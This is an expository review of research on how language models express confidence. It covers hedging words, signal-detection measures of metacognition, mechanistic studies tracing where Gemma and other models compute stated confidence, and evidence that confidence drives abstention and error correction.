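Earlier work tried to learn the scale from right and wrong answers, which are easier to collect than repeated samples. Tian and colleagues had models choose from a list of phrases running from "almost certain" to "almost no chance". They gave each phrase a probability from a survey of 123 people, then replaced it with the model's accuracy when it used that phrase on a separate set of questions. For GPT-4, this lowered ECE from 0.148 to 0.028 on SciQ and from 0.241 to 0.082 on TruthfulQA, but it didn't help on TriviaQA, where the survey values already worked well. The learned values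 hardly changed how well the phrases separated right from wrong answers, so the gains came from matching the phrases to more accurate probabilities.

A translation of hedging words into numbers may not work on questions other than those used to derive it. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, used the argument from private usage a year before Liu and Cohan, but defined a marker's value as the accuracy of the answers that contain it. Across seven models and seven datasets, the average ECE was 0.08 when the values came from the same dataset and 0.18 when they came from a different one. The models' own stated numbers had an ECE of 0.17. The comparison within a dataset favours the markers, because their values came from graded answers and the stated numbers had no such correction. The ranking of the markers also changed between datasets,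 with an average rank correlation of 0.21.

One study compared hedging words with accuracy and the other with internal confidence, but both found that values learned on one task fit that task fairly well and transfer poorly to others. A company that uses a model for one narrow job could therefore assign useful values to the model's hedges from a few thousand marked answers. This would not work for an ordinary user, who asks about subjects as different as medicine and football and rarely finds out which answers were right.

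The meaning a model gives for a hedging word can differ from how it uses the word. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write 12 phrases and give each a distribution of probabilities as its meaning. Models that chose from this list were better calibrated than models using phrases and meanings from a human survey. But the two lists differed in both phrases and meanings, so the result does not establish that GPT-4o described its existing habits correctly. Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 assign probabilities similar to people's for some words but not others, which is evidence about how the models interpret these words rather than how they use them.

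### Poor expression or too few levels?

Liu and Cohan take the small spread between markers (0.08 to 0.29 across the 13 models) as a sign that models fail to express differences in their internal confidence. But it is unclear how large the spread should be. Their paper also lists the probabilities that people assign to 16 common phrases. A speaker putting forward an answer would normally use one of the eight from "about even" (0.50) to "almost certain" (0.95), and the spread of those eight by the same formula is about 0.19. Near-synonyms such as "likely" and "probably" reduce the spread for both people and models. So the narrow spread is weaker evidence of failure than the shifts between tasks.

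A narrow spread could also mean that the model has few distinct levels of confidence to express. Liu and Cohan reply that internal confidence generally ranges from 0 to 1 on each task, and that models with a wider range do not have more distinct markers. This only partly answers the objection, because one sentence at each end is enough to produce the full range. If 95% of sentences had an internal confidence above 0.9, the model would still have little difference in confidence to express through hedges.

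The measurement may also narrow the spread. The judge appears to compare each sentence, hedge included, with the repeated answers. "It might be Lyon" is harder to contradict than "It is Lyon", so sentences with weak hedges may get higher internal confidence than their underlying claims would get alone. In one example, Qwen3 32B wrote that it was "uncertain" that a handball player had been born in Belgrade. The sentence got an internal confidence of 1.00, but the repeated answers may have been consistent in expressing doubt rather than in naming the birthplace.

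Some models struggle to match words to probabilities even when they don't have to assess their own confidence. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models a list of probability estimates for an event, such as a flood, and asked them to pick one of seven phrases from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". They scored each model from 0 to 1 on how well the order of its chosen phrases followed the order of the probabilities, with a penalty for unused phrases. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96, Qwen3 32B 0.78 and a small DeepSeek model 0.18. Giving the models the central probability directly did not improve any score, so the difficulty was in choosing the words, not reading the numbers.

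Poor command of hedging words therefore explains some of the failures of small models, but it is less likely to explain those of the strongest models. GPT-5.4 chose the same phrase every time for a given probability, and its choices were close to expert usage. If a model like this still hedges inconsistently about its own answers, the more likely cause is that its internal confidence does not affect its choice of words, or varies too little to matter.

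Other evidence suggests that a model's hedging can be changed separately from its internal confidence and made to match it more closely. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, averaged a model's hidden states over questions it answered with strong hedges, then subtracted the average for questions it answered plainly. Adding this difference to the hidden states made three small models hedge more, and subtracting it made them hedge less. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average correlation between expressed doubt and semantic entropy was 0.34, and adjusting the hidden states so that the doubt matched the entropy raised the correlation to 0.55. Some of this gain may come from refusals, which count as strong doubt and rose from 19% to 28% of answers.

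In Liu and Cohan's test, Qwen3 8B's hedges had a spread of only 0.18, and a rank correlation of 0.47 when unhedged sentences were excluded. After Liu and colleagues' reinforcement learning, the same model stated numbers that followed its sampling consistency much more closely. It is therefore unlikely that this model completely lacks distinct levels of confidence. But the training may have taught it to estimate its consistency rather than to express an estimate it already had.

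## How well confidence separates a model's right answers from its wrong ones

When a model expresses the same confidence in all its answers, it may lack information about which ones are wrong, or it may have that information and fail to express it. Psychologists have long faced the same problem when studying people, and researchers have begun to apply methods from psychology to language models.

### Doing a task and judging the result

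Psychologists call answering a question a type 1 task and judging one's own answer a type 2 task. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) distinguishes two aspects of type 2 judgements. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well confidence separates a subject's right answers from its wrong ones. Metacognitive bias is the overall tendency to be confident, whether the answers are right or wrong.

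Suppose a model answers 100 questions and labels its confidence in each answer "high" or "low". (These figures are invented.)

| | High confidence | Low confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Wrong | 15 | 15 | 30 |

The type 2 hit rate is the share of right answers given with high confidence, 60/70, or 0.86. The type 2 false-alarm rate is the share of wrong answers given with high confidence, 15/30, or 0.50. With only two levels of confidence, the AUROC is (1 + 0.86 − 0.50) / 2, or 0.68. With more levels, researchers use each one in turn as the cut-off for "high", plot the pairs of rates, and measure the area under the curve. Because AUROC depends only on how confidence ranks the answers, it measures sensitivity and not bias.

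### Why a high AUROC may only mean an easy task

Signal detection theory, which comes from the study of perception, connects the two kinds of task. For a model that labels film reviews positive or negative, the theory assumes that each review yields evidence in the form of a single number, which is higher the more positive the review seems. The evidence from negative reviews follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the evidence from positive reviews follows the same curve shifted to the right. The model answers "positive" if the evidence is above a cut-off called the criterion. It makes mistakes because the curves overlap.

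The distance between the two peaks, written *d*′ ("d prime"), measures skill at the task. Researchers can calculate it and the criterion *c* from the model's answers:

*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]

Here the hit rate is the share of positive reviews that the model labels positive, and the false-alarm rate is the share of negative reviews that it labels positive. The function *z* converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so *z*(0.84) is about 1 and *z*(0.16) is about −1. A model with a hit rate of 0.84 and a false-alarm rate of 0.16 has a *d*′ of about 2 and a criterion, *c*, of 0. If the model tended to answer "positive" more often, both rates would rise and *c* would fall, but *d*′ could stay the same.

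The same evidence can supply the confidence. A review far from the criterion is a clear case, and one close to it is doubtful. An ideal observer bases its confidence entirely on this distance and wastes none of the evidence, but its AUROC still depends on *d*′. With a criterion of 0 and a fine-grained confidence scale, the theory gives these values:

| *d*′ | Answers right | AUROC of an ideal observer |
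|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 |

All three observers judge their own answers as well as anyone could, so the AUROC rises only because the task gets easier. At the other extreme, Fleming and Lau point out that someone guessing at random cannot know which answers are right, because they are right only by chance.

Maniscalco and Lau introduced a measure called meta-*d*′ in 2012 to deal with this problem. It is the *d*′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Suppose a model labels 84% of the reviews correctly, which gives a *d*′ of 2, but its confidence has an AUROC of only 0.66. An ideal observer with that AUROC would have a *d*′ of 1, so the model's meta-*d*′ is about 1. (In practice, software searches for the value that makes the whole pattern of ratings most likely.)

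The M-ratio is meta-*d*′ divided by *d*′. Here it is 0.5, so the model's confidence reflects about half of the evidence behind its answers. An M-ratio of 1 is ideal, but the ratio can exceed 1 if more information arrives between the answer and the confidence rating.

### GPT-5 and two other models on two-choice tasks

*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) measured the M-ratio of three models on three tasks. The models judged whether a piece of a film review was positive or negative, whether a sentence came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from a sentence. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The film-review task had 20,000 items, and the other two had 10,000 each.

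| Task | Model | *d*′ | M-ratio | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 3.24 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| | Mistral Medium | 3.27 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Speech or writing | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 2.52 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| | Mistral Medium | 2.30 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Deleted "the" | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 1.26 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
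| | Mistral Medium | 1.24 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

Every M-ratio is below 1, but the best are close to it. GPT-5's AUROC is much higher on film reviews than on the other tasks, but its M-ratio hardly changes, so most of the difference in AUROC is not due to GPT-5 judging its own answers better. The two measures can also rank models in opposite orders. DeepSeek on film reviews has a higher AUROC than Mistral on speech or writing, but a lower M-ratio.

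Tied confidence ratings are probably part of the reason, along with differences in *d*′. The models used the full confidence scale only on film reviews, and Mistral otherwise used little more than two of the five ratings. This creates many ties, which pull the AUROC towards 0.5, while meta-*d*′ allows for where a model places its cut-offs between ratings. Mistral's meta-*d*′ on the deleted "the" was 0.86, which would give an ideal observer with a fine-grained scale an AUROC of about 0.64, but Mistral's actual AUROC was 0.55.

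Another experiment tested whether the models' criteria would shift when the prompt warned that one of the two answers carried a high risk. On film reviews, GPT-5's criterion moved from 0.25 to −0.63 or 0.93, depending on which answer was risky, and in each case the model gave the risky answer less readily. The other two models' criteria mostly shifted in the right direction too, but by less.

### Open-ended questions

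Most questions people ask a chatbot have more than two possible answers, so there are no two bell curves from which to calculate *d*′. Some researchers use right and wrong answers as the two curves instead. Cacioli (2026) explains in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* that this fails because *d*′ and meta-*d*′ then come from the same table of confidence and correctness, which makes the M-ratio close to 1 by construction. This mistake was in an earlier version of the paper.

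The revised version measures how much of the uncertainty about correctness the confidence removes:

information share = *I*(correctness; confidence) / *H*(correctness)

*H* is entropy, the uncertainty about whether an answer is right, and *I* is how much knowing the confidence reduces that uncertainty. In the example of 100 answers, knowing the confidence reduces the uncertainty from 0.88 bits to 0.78 bits, or by 11%.

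Cacioli tested four small models on 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures, which gave 224,000 answers. The confidence signal was internal, the average log probability of the answer's tokens. These are the results at a temperature of 1.0, with the first three columns of figures from TriviaQA:

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Information share | Information share, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
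| Llama 3 8B, base | 48% | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Mistral 7B | 56% | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3 8B, tuned | 58% | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 63% | 0.76 | 0.15 | 0.11 |

Gemma, the most accurate model on TriviaQA, had the least informative token probabilities there. If each model answered only the half of the questions with the highest confidence scores, accuracy would rise by 26 points for base Llama and 17 points for Gemma, but Gemma would still be more accurate, at 80% compared with 74%. The paper describes Gemma's probabilities as the least informative on both datasets, but its own figures show that Mistral's are less informative on Natural Questions.

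The models ranked in the same order by information share as by AUROC on both datasets. Unlike the M-ratio, the information share does not correct for skill. For the ideal observer described earlier, it rises from about 0.06 when *d*′ is 1 to about 0.32 when *d*′ is 3.

A marking error affected the results more than the choice of measure did. The original scoring software missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, often because the right name was inside a longer sentence. Correcting this raised Mistral's accuracy by 13 points and moved it from first to third in information share. The earlier version had reported that confidence became less informative as accuracy rose, with the four models' ranking by accuracy exactly reversed when ranked by informativeness. With the corrected labels, that pattern is weaker on TriviaQA and absent on Natural Questions. Any type 2 measure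 will treat confidence in a right answer as misplaced if the answer is marked wrong, so this kind of marking error puts wordy models at a disadvantage.

### Does a different confidence scale help?

In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) tested whether models judge their answers better on some rating scales than on others. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered general-knowledge questions, maths problems and questions about common misconceptions. On the usual 0–100 scale, each model's three most common ratings made up 78% to 92% of its total, another case of the score collapse described earlier.

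The reported M-ratios ranged from 0.62 to 0.92 on that scale. On a scale from 0 to 20, they were 0.03 to 0.07 higher for all six models, and 0.08 higher for a seventh. On a scale from 60 to 100, they fell to between 0.43 and 0.69 because the models kept their ratings near the top. On an unusual scale from 3 to 38, the smaller Qwen3 model gave 21% of its ratings well outside the permitted range.

These M-ratios are hard to interpret because the paper's formulas for *d*′ and meta-*d*′ both use the share of right and wrong answers with confidence above a cut-off. As written, the ratio compares confidence with confidence instead of with skill at the task. Cacioli abandoned the measure for open-ended questions because of this problem.

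The formula given for meta-*d*′ is also the formula for an older measure, type 2 *d*′, which is *z*(type 2 hit rate) − *z*(type 2 false-alarm rate). For the 100 invented answers it would be 1.07. Fleming and Lau advise against this measure because it changes with bias. A new scale can easily change bias. Dai and Wang count confidence as high if it is more than 90% or 95% of the way up the scale. On a 0–10 scale, only a 10 passes either cut-off, while on a 0–20 scale, a 19 passes the lower one. Some of the 0–20 scale's advantage may therefore come from which ratings count as high. The clustering on round numbers does not depend on these formulas.

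### Temperature and the shape of the evidence

In experiments on people, changing the rewards for different answers moves the criterion without changing *d*′. Temperature might have the same effect on a model. Cacioli (2026) tested this in *LLMs as Signal Detectors* on 168,000 answers from three models, a subset of the 224,000 answers above.

The idea failed because raising the temperature from 0.1 to 2.0 not only shifted the criterion but also raised the AUROC of token probability, by 0.07 to 0.15 in all six combinations of model and dataset. The models did not become more knowledgeable, and base Llama's accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 59% to 34%. Changing the temperature can change the answer being judged, whereas changing the rewards in a perception experiment leaves the stimulus the same. AUROC probably rose because a high temperature produces more improbable answers, which are often wrong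 and easy to recognise by their low scores.

The later paper analyzed the same answers but found that the information share hardly changed between temperatures of 0.3 and 1.0 in three of the four models. The two papers group the token scores differently, which can alter the results considerably. At a temperature of 1.0, before the marking correction, Mistral's AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.71 in one paper and 0.86 in the other.

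Grouping also affects the test for equal variance, the assumption that both bell curves are equally wide. Researchers use *z* to convert the hit and false-alarm rates at several cut-offs, then plot them against each other. If the scores follow bell curves, the points form a straight line whose slope is the spread of the scores for wrong answers divided by the spread for right ones. Base Llama's slope was 0.78 in the earlier paper and 1.18 in the later one, so it is unclear whether right or wrong answers have more variable scores. Even a reliable slope would not show whether meta-*d*′ suits these models because, as Fleming and Lau note, evidence for right and wrong answers has unequal spread even when the two original curves are equally wide.

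The theory also treats trials as independent and equally difficult, and assumes the variation comes from noise inside the observer. This fits a person looking at a faint light many times. A model that uses greedy decoding will normally give the same answer to the same question, so nearly all the variation comes from the questions. Servajean and Servajean started a new conversation for each item, which stops one answer from affecting the next. But some of their film-review items were fragments, and if several came from the same sentence, those items would not be independent. When a test mixes easy and hard questions, confidence can also separate right answers from wrong ones just by being lower on the harder questions.

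The M-ratio also has weaknesses when used to measure people. *Measuring metacognitive performance* (Guggenmos, 2021) found that it still depends somewhat on task performance and that a person's score varies considerably between tests. *Dynamic influences on static measures of metacognition* reports that it also changes with how cautiously people respond. But *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) found no alternative that was clearly better. The M-ratio remains a sensible choice for two-choice tasks, though small differences between models deserve little weight.

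### Finding where the information is lost

Measuring internal and stated confidence on the same answers can show why stated confidence fails to separate right answers from wrong ones. If neither measure separates them, the model may lack the information to do so. If only the internal measure does, the model has the information but its stated confidence doesn't reflect it. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, report that token-based measures tend to have greater metacognitive sensitivity than stated confidence, which suggests that some information is lost when models state their confidence.

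Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, gave seven small models 524 trivia questions and asked for a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. On average, 92% of the stated scores were 95 or higher, and two models never gave a score below 50. The AUROC ranged from 0.53 to 0.68, and all of the separation between right and wrong answers came from the few answers with lower scores.

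Cacioli also tried ten verbal categories in place of numbers, but accuracy fell below 5% in five of the seven models. The prompt printed in the paper includes an instruction to rate "the answer above" but no instruction to give an answer. That may explain the low accuracy, so we can learn little from this test about whether words work better than numbers.

Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, compared several signals in Gemma 3 4B on 1,000 held-out trivia questions:

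| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.55 |
| Entropy of the first token | 0.70 |
| Probe on the first layer | 0.62 |
| Probe on the last layer | 0.81 |
| Probe on a middle layer | 0.84 |

All of these probes used the hidden state at the end of the answer, which clearly contained information that the model's stated confidence did not convey. Training on answers marked right or wrong gave the probes an advantage, but token entropy had no such training and still did much better than stated confidence.

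### Training the signal into speech

In the same paper, Cacioli tried to close the gap by training Gemma to state better confidence numbers. Cacioli preregistered the experiment, filing the plan and the criteria for success before collecting the results. Gemma answered each of 2,000 training questions ten times, then was trained to state a confidence based on how many of those answers were correct, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten.

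Under the plan, training used only the 1,107 questions whose most common answer was correct, so that the model would not learn false answers. This removed nearly all the examples of low confidence. After training, the AUROC of stated confidence had fallen from 0.55 to 0.51 and accuracy from 57% to 50%, which counted as a failure under the rules set in advance.

In an unplanned experiment, Cacioli then trained the model again on all 2,000 questions, and the AUROC rose to 0.77. It was only 0.50 when the confidence targets were shuffled among the questions, so learning the format was not enough. The trained model almost always stated either 5% or 95%. It was right 22% of the time at 5% and 77% of the time at 95%, so its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well but was still poorly calibrated. Accuracy again fell to 50%. The experiment used one model and one training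 run.

The paper calls the number of correct answers out of ten "self-consistency" and reports an AUROC of 0.999 for it. Counting correct answers requires the answer key, so a model could not use this signal on a new question. The training taught Gemma to predict correctness, much as Lin and colleagues had taught GPT-3. The result shows that stated confidence can become nearly as informative as a probe on the last layer, but it does not show that the model learned to report what the probe detects.

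Training of this kind also transfers unevenly. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that confidence training on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, raised AUROC on that set from 0.57 to 0.72. Training on maths problems or trivia alone raised it only to 0.59. Training on all three together raised AUROC from 0.67 to 0.75 on medical questions, but only from 0.55 to 0.58 on legal ones. If training had taught the model to report one general internal signal, the benefit should have carried over more easily.

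## How a model produces a confidence statement

A model's hidden states often contain more information about which answers are right than its stated confidence does. To find out where that information is lost, researchers have to trace how the model produces the statement. They have concentrated on two questions. The first is whether the model computes its confidence only when asked for it or has already done so by the end of its answer. The second is whether the stated confidence reflects the token probabilities of the answer or comes from a separate evaluation.

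### First-order and second-order accounts

Fleming and Daw (2017) set out two accounts of where confidence in human decisions comes from. In a first-order account, the same signal determines both the answer and the confidence in it. In a second-order account, a partly independent process evaluates the answer and can mark it as wrong.

For a language model, the obvious first-order signal is token probability. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) compare the two accounts to recall and recognition in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*. Someone who fails to recall a name may still recognise that a suggested name is wrong. Kumaran and colleagues argue that a purely first-order system could never detect its own mistakes, because greedy decoding always picks the answer with the highest probability.

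A first-order system cannot judge its own answer to be probably wrong when there are only two options, but it can when the question is open. If a model gives one name a probability of 0.30 and no other name more than 0.10, the first name is its best guess but is still probably wrong. Even then, a first-order system could not prefer a different answer to the one it chose.

### Tracing the rating through Gemma 3 27B

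*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, a paper from a team at Google DeepMind, investigates both questions. The experiments mainly used Gemma 3 27B, an open model with 62 layers, on trivia questions. The model first answered each question. A second prompt then showed it the question and its answer, and asked it to choose one of ten phrases, from "No chance" (0.0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1.0). These ratings had an AUROC of 0.71 and an ECE of 0.12, so they carried information about whether the answers were correct, which the researchers could then trace.

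The two most important positions in the second prompt are the line break straight after the answer and the final colon, where the model computes the first token of its rating. A hidden state can depend only on the text up to its own token. The request for a rating comes after the line break, so any evaluation in the hidden state at the line break can't be a response to that request.

The team altered hidden states in several ways and checked whether the model's confidence rating changed. As a control, they did the same at the token just after the line break, where steering, patching and swapping had essentially no effect on the rating.

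Steering adds a fixed direction to a hidden state. The team averaged the hidden states from 25 answers rated "Almost certain" and subtracted the average from 25 rated "No chance":

new hidden state = old hidden state + α × (high-confidence average − low-confidence average)

All 50 answers were right, so the direction could not simply be separating right answers from wrong ones. A positive α raised the ratings and a negative α lowered them. The effect was largest in layers 21 to 25 at the line break and in layers 30 to 35 at the colon.

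Patching damages a computation and then restores one piece of it. The team replaced the answer's tokens with averages from other trials, which lowered confidence to the bottom of the scale, and then put back the original hidden state at one position and one layer. Restoring the hidden state at the line break at layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence. A rating that had fallen from 0.95 to 0.05 would rise to about 0.27. Restoring the colon's hidden state in later layers recovered nearly all the lost confidence, but this is much less informative because that state directly produces the rating.

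Swapping moves a hidden state from one question to another. Replacing the hidden state at the line break of a high-confidence answer with that of a low-confidence answer lowered the confidence rating, and the reverse swap raised a low rating. Swaps between answers with similar ratings had less effect. The hidden state at the line break must therefore carry information about confidence as well as the content of the answer.

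Attention is the part of each layer that passes information between tokens, and attention blocking stops one token from drawing information directly from another. The main version of this test used a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. Blocking the colon's attention to the question and answer changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than blocking its attention to the control token. Blocking the colon's attention to the line break changed about 21%, with the largest effect in layers 30 to 36. Blocking the line break's attention to the answer changed about 20%, mostly in layers 22 to 28.

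The order of the layers suggests that information about confidence gathers at the line break and later moves to the colon, where the model writes the rating. The team calls this cached retrieval, as opposed to computing confidence just in time. A similar pattern appeared with ratings from 0 to 100, on maths problems, in the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B, and in one reasoning model.

The line break is unlikely to be the only route, though. In the longer prompt with ten phrases, cutting every later token off from the answer changed about 70% of the ratings, and 40% still changed when the route through the line break was left open. That prompt has more than a hundred tokens between the line break and the colon, and some of them apparently take information directly from the answer, so the model may do some evaluation after the request. The team describes cached retrieval as the dominant mechanism, not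 the sole one. It may be dominant, since changing a single layer at a single token could hardly have the full effect, but the partial results don't establish this.

The second prompt also opens by telling the model that it will see a question and an answer it gave before, which could itself encourage the model to evaluate the answer. The experiments show that Gemma evaluates an answer before anyone requests a rating, but it may not do so in an ordinary conversation.

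### How much comes from token probability?

The team tried to predict Gemma's confidence ratings from six summaries of the log probabilities of its answer tokens: the average, lowest, highest, and variance, plus the values for the first and last tokens. Together they explained 10% of the variance in the ratings, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.32. The hidden state at the line break explained a further 38%.

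The choice of context is not why the figure for token probability is low, since the probabilities came from the prompt that had produced the answers, the more informative of the two contexts that Kim and Kang compared. The average log probability explained 8.4% of the variance in the ratings that Gemma gave later, but only 4.9% in the ratings it gave in the same run as its answers.

The 38% figure is less reliable because it depends on how researchers fit the probe. Another analysis in the same paper, with a different setting, gives about 75% for the line break and 20% for the token just before the answer. Gemma computes the first token of its answer at that earlier token, so a first-order signal should be available there. But steering, patching and averaging out the hidden state there had no effect on the ratings.

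These results count heavily against the simplest first-order account, in which the model just reads off its token probabilities. It is less clear what the separate evaluation consists of. The team suggests that the model assesses how well the answer fits the question, but the probe could be picking up something simpler, such as how familiar the names are. (Whether such an evaluation amounts to introspection is a separate question.)

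### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar find a much weaker connection between what a model's hidden states reveal about its accuracy and the confidence it states. They trained one probe to predict how often a model would get a question right in repeated attempts, and another to predict the confidence it would state. The weights of each probe define a direction in the space of hidden states. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions *a* and *b* line up:

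cosine similarity = Σ *aᵢbᵢ* / (√Σ *aᵢ*² × √Σ *bᵢ*²)

Cosine similarity is 1 if two directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. In the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, the probes explained up to 55% of the variance in accuracy and 85% of the variance in stated confidence, but the cosine similarity between their directions stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has the information it needs but does not use it when stating its confidence.

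Directions at right angles can still give related readings. Suppose two numbers in a hidden state are always equal, and one probe uses only the first while another uses only the second. The probes' weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so their similarity is zero, but their readings are identical. Miao and Ungar checked for this by finding several directions each for accuracy and stated confidence. The strongest correlation between a combination of accuracy directions and a combination of confidence directions was between 0.23 and 0.36 in most layers, and never exceeded 0.40. Deleting ten accuracy directions left the confidence probe with at least 96% of its explanatory power. Accuracy and stated confidence therefore seem to be weakly related in this model.

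Miao and Ungar also asked for confidence at a different point than the DeepMind experiments did. Their prompt told the model not to solve the problem, only to rate its chance of solving it. The model had no answer to evaluate, so the result has little bearing on what happens at the line break after an answer.

Miao and Ungar also steered stated confidence, moving Llama 3.1 8B's average on maths problems from 45% down to 18% or up to 86%. They found the steering direction by adding notes to the prompt, such as one telling the model to assume it was likely wrong, and comparing the hidden states behind high and low confidence ratings. The direction may therefore partly reflect how the model follows instructions about confidence.

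They then used the accuracy probe to set a target for each question and steered the model's stated confidence towards it. This cut the ECE of Mistral 7B on maths problems from 0.351 to 0.033. The result suggests that the hidden states contain a good estimate of accuracy and that stated confidence is easy to change. But the researchers linked the two themselves, so it doesn't show that the model could use the estimate unaided when stating its confidence.

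### Components that push the number up

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that inflate its confidence in wrong answers. They tested versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, which answered a question and then rated their confidence from 0 to 99. For each wrong answer, the researchers substituted the right one and measured the change in

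preference for high confidence = average score of high numbers − average score of low numbers

where the scores are the raw ones that the model computes before softmax. They concentrated on cases where the substitution sharply lowered this preference, meaning that the model was more confident in its own mistake than in the truth.

A small group of components, mainly in the middle and late layers, accounted for most of the difference. Removing the 3,000 most important connections, out of more than 500,000, eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high numbers in the four settings tested. Most of the top ten components were the same on all three datasets.

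Weakening these ten components while the model rated its confidence cut Qwen's ECE on PopQA from 0.492 to 0.111. Llama's fell from 0.570 to 0.018 when the researchers overwrote the components with the same average for every question. But overwriting could easily make the model give nearly the same number every time, which can produce a low ECE by itself. Llama's Brier score after overwriting was 0.161. This score is the average squared gap between confidence and a value of 1 for right or 0 for wrong, so a model with 20% accuracy would score 0.16 by giving 20% confidence every time. A milder adjustment gave Llama a higher ECE of 0.063 but a better Brier score of 0.146, so it probably preserved more of the variation in confidence between answers.

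The choice of cases also affects what the components represent. A model that rates its own wrong answer as more plausible than the right one would state lower confidence after the substitution even if it reported its evaluation perfectly. In that case, the components might be passing on a mistaken evaluation. Zhao and colleagues think it more likely that the components bias the model towards high confidence by default, because in further tests they responded to the model's answer largely regardless of whether it was right.

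Miao and Ungar cite similar evidence from ADVICE, a 2026 paper by Seo, Lim and Kim, which found that stated confidence is largely independent of the answer. According to Miao and Ungar, ADVICE identifies this independence as a cause of overconfidence and proposes further training to fix it. Taken literally, the finding conflicts with the patching experiment, where scrambling the answer dropped Gemma's confidence to the bottom of the scale. Kim and Kang's tests with supplied answers suggest how both results could be true. Confidence dropped sharply only for absurd answers, so it may depend heavily on whether an answer makes sense but very little on which sensible answer it is.

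How often a model overstates its certainty also depends on the form of the statement. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) compares three ways for a model to show uncertainty. When the model should have been uncertain, it expressed certainty 14% of the time in words, 27% when it could abstain, and 80% when it gave a number. This large difference suggests that much of the overconfidence in numbers arises while the model is producing the number, after any evaluation. Ji and colleagues provide similar evidence for words, since adding or subtracting the hedging direction they found changed how strongly a model hedged. It is not clear whether hedges and numbers depend on the same direction.

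### Parts of one process

Most of these findings fit a single process. The model produces an answer and, at the end of it, computes an evaluation of the answer that token probability only partly predicts. Later computation turns this evaluation into a number or a hedge, often shifting it towards high confidence. The DeepMind experiments mostly concern the evaluation, while the work of Zhao and colleagues, the work of Ji and colleagues, and Miao and Ungar's steering experiments mainly concern the later stage.

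Researchers still disagree about how good the evaluation is. The DeepMind team describes it as sophisticated, while Zhao and colleagues describe a core of components that is insensitive to correctness. Model size may explain part of the disagreement, since Gemma has nine times as many parameters as the models in *Wired for Overconfidence*, and case selection may explain more. None of these studies traced all the stages in one model on the same questions, so the sequence is a reasonable reconstruction rather than an established mechanism.

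### Abstaining and correcting mistakes

If a model really evaluates its answers, the evaluation might also affect what it does with them. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first requiring an answer and then allowing them to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%, up from 63.7% when it had to answer everything. In all four models, token probability and stated confidence from the first round each helped predict which questions the model would skip, beyond what the other predicted. Stated confidence added this information even though it was worse than token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones.

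The same team steered Gemma 3 27B just before it answered. The abstention rate was 28.2% without steering, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers built the steering direction from trials that differed in the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining. A push along that direction would almost automatically change the abstention rate. The paper describes its overall results as consistent with a second-order account but not proof of one.

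In this experiment, the hidden state just before the answer explained up to 39% of the variance in stated confidence. The same position mattered little in the trivia experiments, but here the questions were multiple-choice, so the model had already processed all the possible answers by that point and could start evaluating them earlier.

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* gives better evidence that the evaluation a model makes after answering affects its later behaviour. Gemma 3 27B answered trivia questions, judged whether each answer was correct, and then answered again. It judged 98% of its right answers to be correct, but also 68% of its wrong ones. Its accuracy rose from 75.5% on the first attempt to 79.2% on the second.

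Among the wrong answers, token probability did not predict which mistakes Gemma would catch (AUROC 0.48). Stated confidence did better (0.74), and the hidden state at the line break did better still (0.89 or 0.96, depending on the analysis), so the stated number leaves out much of the information in the evaluation. The hidden state also weakly predicted which corrections would succeed (0.61), while stated confidence barely did (0.52).

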